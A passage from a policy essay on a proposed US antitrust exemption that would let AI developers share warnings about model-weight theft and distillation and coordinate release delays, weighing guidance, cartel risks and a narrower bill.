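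The bill's endorsers include several AI safety groups, an association that shares security information among health organisations, and Google, the only frontier developer on the list. The Law Reform Institute, whose president is Schnabel, also endorsed it. The institute commented on the 2000 guidelines, drafted an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. Its arguments deserve attention, but its several contributions to the supporters' case count as support from one organisation.

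### The case for guidance alone

Many antitrust lawyers accept that AI developers need clearer rules but don't want Congress to write them. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which contains answers from experts it had chosen from across the political spectrum. The most common view was that an exemption was unnecessary but agency guidance would be useful. Some thought existing law was enough by itself, and at least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

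The Chamber, a business lobby, asked whether antitrust law should treat an agreement on "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities" as ordinary cooperation or give it special protection. It didn't ask about warnings. An expert who opposed an exemption for joint delays might accept one for sharing an attacker's server address, so the survey is little evidence of what experts think about the part of the bill that matters most after an intrusion. The Chamber also didn't publish a count of the answers or name the people it quoted.

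The respondents had good reasons for preferring guidance. Congress might write rules that new technology soon made obsolete, or let short-term politics shape them. Agencies can also change guidance more easily than Congress can change a statute. One respondent feared that if safety could justify reduced competition, companies would ask for the same treatment for many other social goals. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out.

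Several respondents suggested letters in which the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission gives its opinion of a specific plan. Miller likewise thinks companies already have several routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Schnabel and Crane reply that these routes are often too slow or too formal. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, lets companies reduce their antitrust risk by notifying the government of a joint venture, but they argue that researchers who need to compare findings quickly can't usually draw up the formal contracts this would involve.

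The objection about speed is much stronger for research on a new danger than for a permanent warning channel, which the Justice Department could review before an attack. The greater weakness of guidance is that agencies can withdraw it without replacing it. Experts on the Chamber's panel liked that an agency can withdraw guidance that is no longer useful, but after the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines, companies had no replacement for at least a year and a half.

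### The fear of a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually to charge more or spend less. Critics of an exemption think a joint slowdown could let AI developers do both. The developers could spend less on competing to train the next model while subscribers paid the same price for slower improvement.

Ferguson's remarks suggest why a slowdown by the leading companies might not let everyone else catch up. If the leaders also obtained regulations that newcomers couldn't afford to meet, they could slow down without losing their position. This is a better argument than a general distrust of large companies, because it explains how the exemption and the regulations would work together. President Trump's own objection to regulation doesn't fit this argument well. He said that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies, and a rule that did so could hardly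 protect them from competitors.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but also offers a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead. Another argument, made in the lawsuit, is that if each developer has to answer for its own safety decisions, none can deflect blame by citing a standard they all chose.

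The July bill gives these critics some support. Companies would choose which risk to cite, and they could begin a delay as soon as they had sent a notice that the public would never see. The bill's ban on price-fixing, boycotts and market division applies expressly to the clause on information but not to the clause on delays. Companies would still have to prove that reducing a risk was their exclusive purpose. A secret plan to raise prices would fail that test, but a customer could challenge the plan only after finding out about it.

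Requiring approval, or a short public summary of each notice, would address much of this criticism. The companies might object that a summary would reveal a dangerous ability to the people they most want to keep it from.

### Warnings and slowdowns in the same bill

The recorded objections from Ferguson, Hawley, the plaintiffs and the administration are about slowing down, collaborating in general or keeping out competitors. None singles out warnings about intruders. The July bill covers coordinated delays and warnings in the same section, so a senator who dislikes the delays has to vote against protection for warnings too. After September, any bill described as an AI antitrust exemption also has to overcome the suspicion that Anthropic's proposal aroused.

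This has probably made the less controversial part harder to pass, but there is little evidence for it. The senators' proposal appears to have lost its place in the defence bill before Amodei's essay, so the September dispute can't explain that. The proposal already covered coordinated delays by then, but nobody has said publicly that this was why it lost its place. Uncontroversial measures can also stall. Long-term renewal of the 2015 sharing law has stalled, though that law has nothing to do with slowing AI.

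The sponsors also have reasons to keep the two parts together. If distillers can copy any of several similar models, defending against them involves both sharing evidence about them and limiting early releases. Some of the safety groups that endorsed the bill may also care more about delaying releases than about sharing network addresses, and a bill without the delays might lose their support.

That reasoning doesn't apply to the theft of weights, because B can block an intruder that attacked A without either company changing its release plans. Congress could therefore treat theft separately, but deleting the clause on delays would not be enough. The clause on information covers all six risks, including AI that improves itself. If a developer learned how close its rival was to building such a system, it would have information of great commercial value and much of what it needed to plan a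 joint slowdown.

A narrower bill could protect warnings about attempts to copy or tamper with a model, using Schiff and Banks's existing definition of unauthorised access. It should drop the conditions about the attacker's nationality and the model's abilities. The developer giving the warning often can't establish the attacker's nationality in time, and neither fact affects how the developer receiving it should respond. The bill should also keep the 2015 law's exclusions for customer lists and future plans. Distillation would need separate treatment because the evidence of it is often customer details.

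The agencies could act sooner than Congress by reissuing the 2014 statement with an example about model weights. This would not commit them to any position on slowdowns. Ferguson's suspicion of a request for both regulation and an exemption would be no reason to refuse.

Until then, the lawsuit may make developers' lawyers more cautious about any contact with the other defendants. Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google make the four models that Chinese companies are accused of copying, so they have more reason than most to warn one another. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs will probably demand records of what the companies said to each other, which gives security staff another reason to leave release dates out of their warnings.
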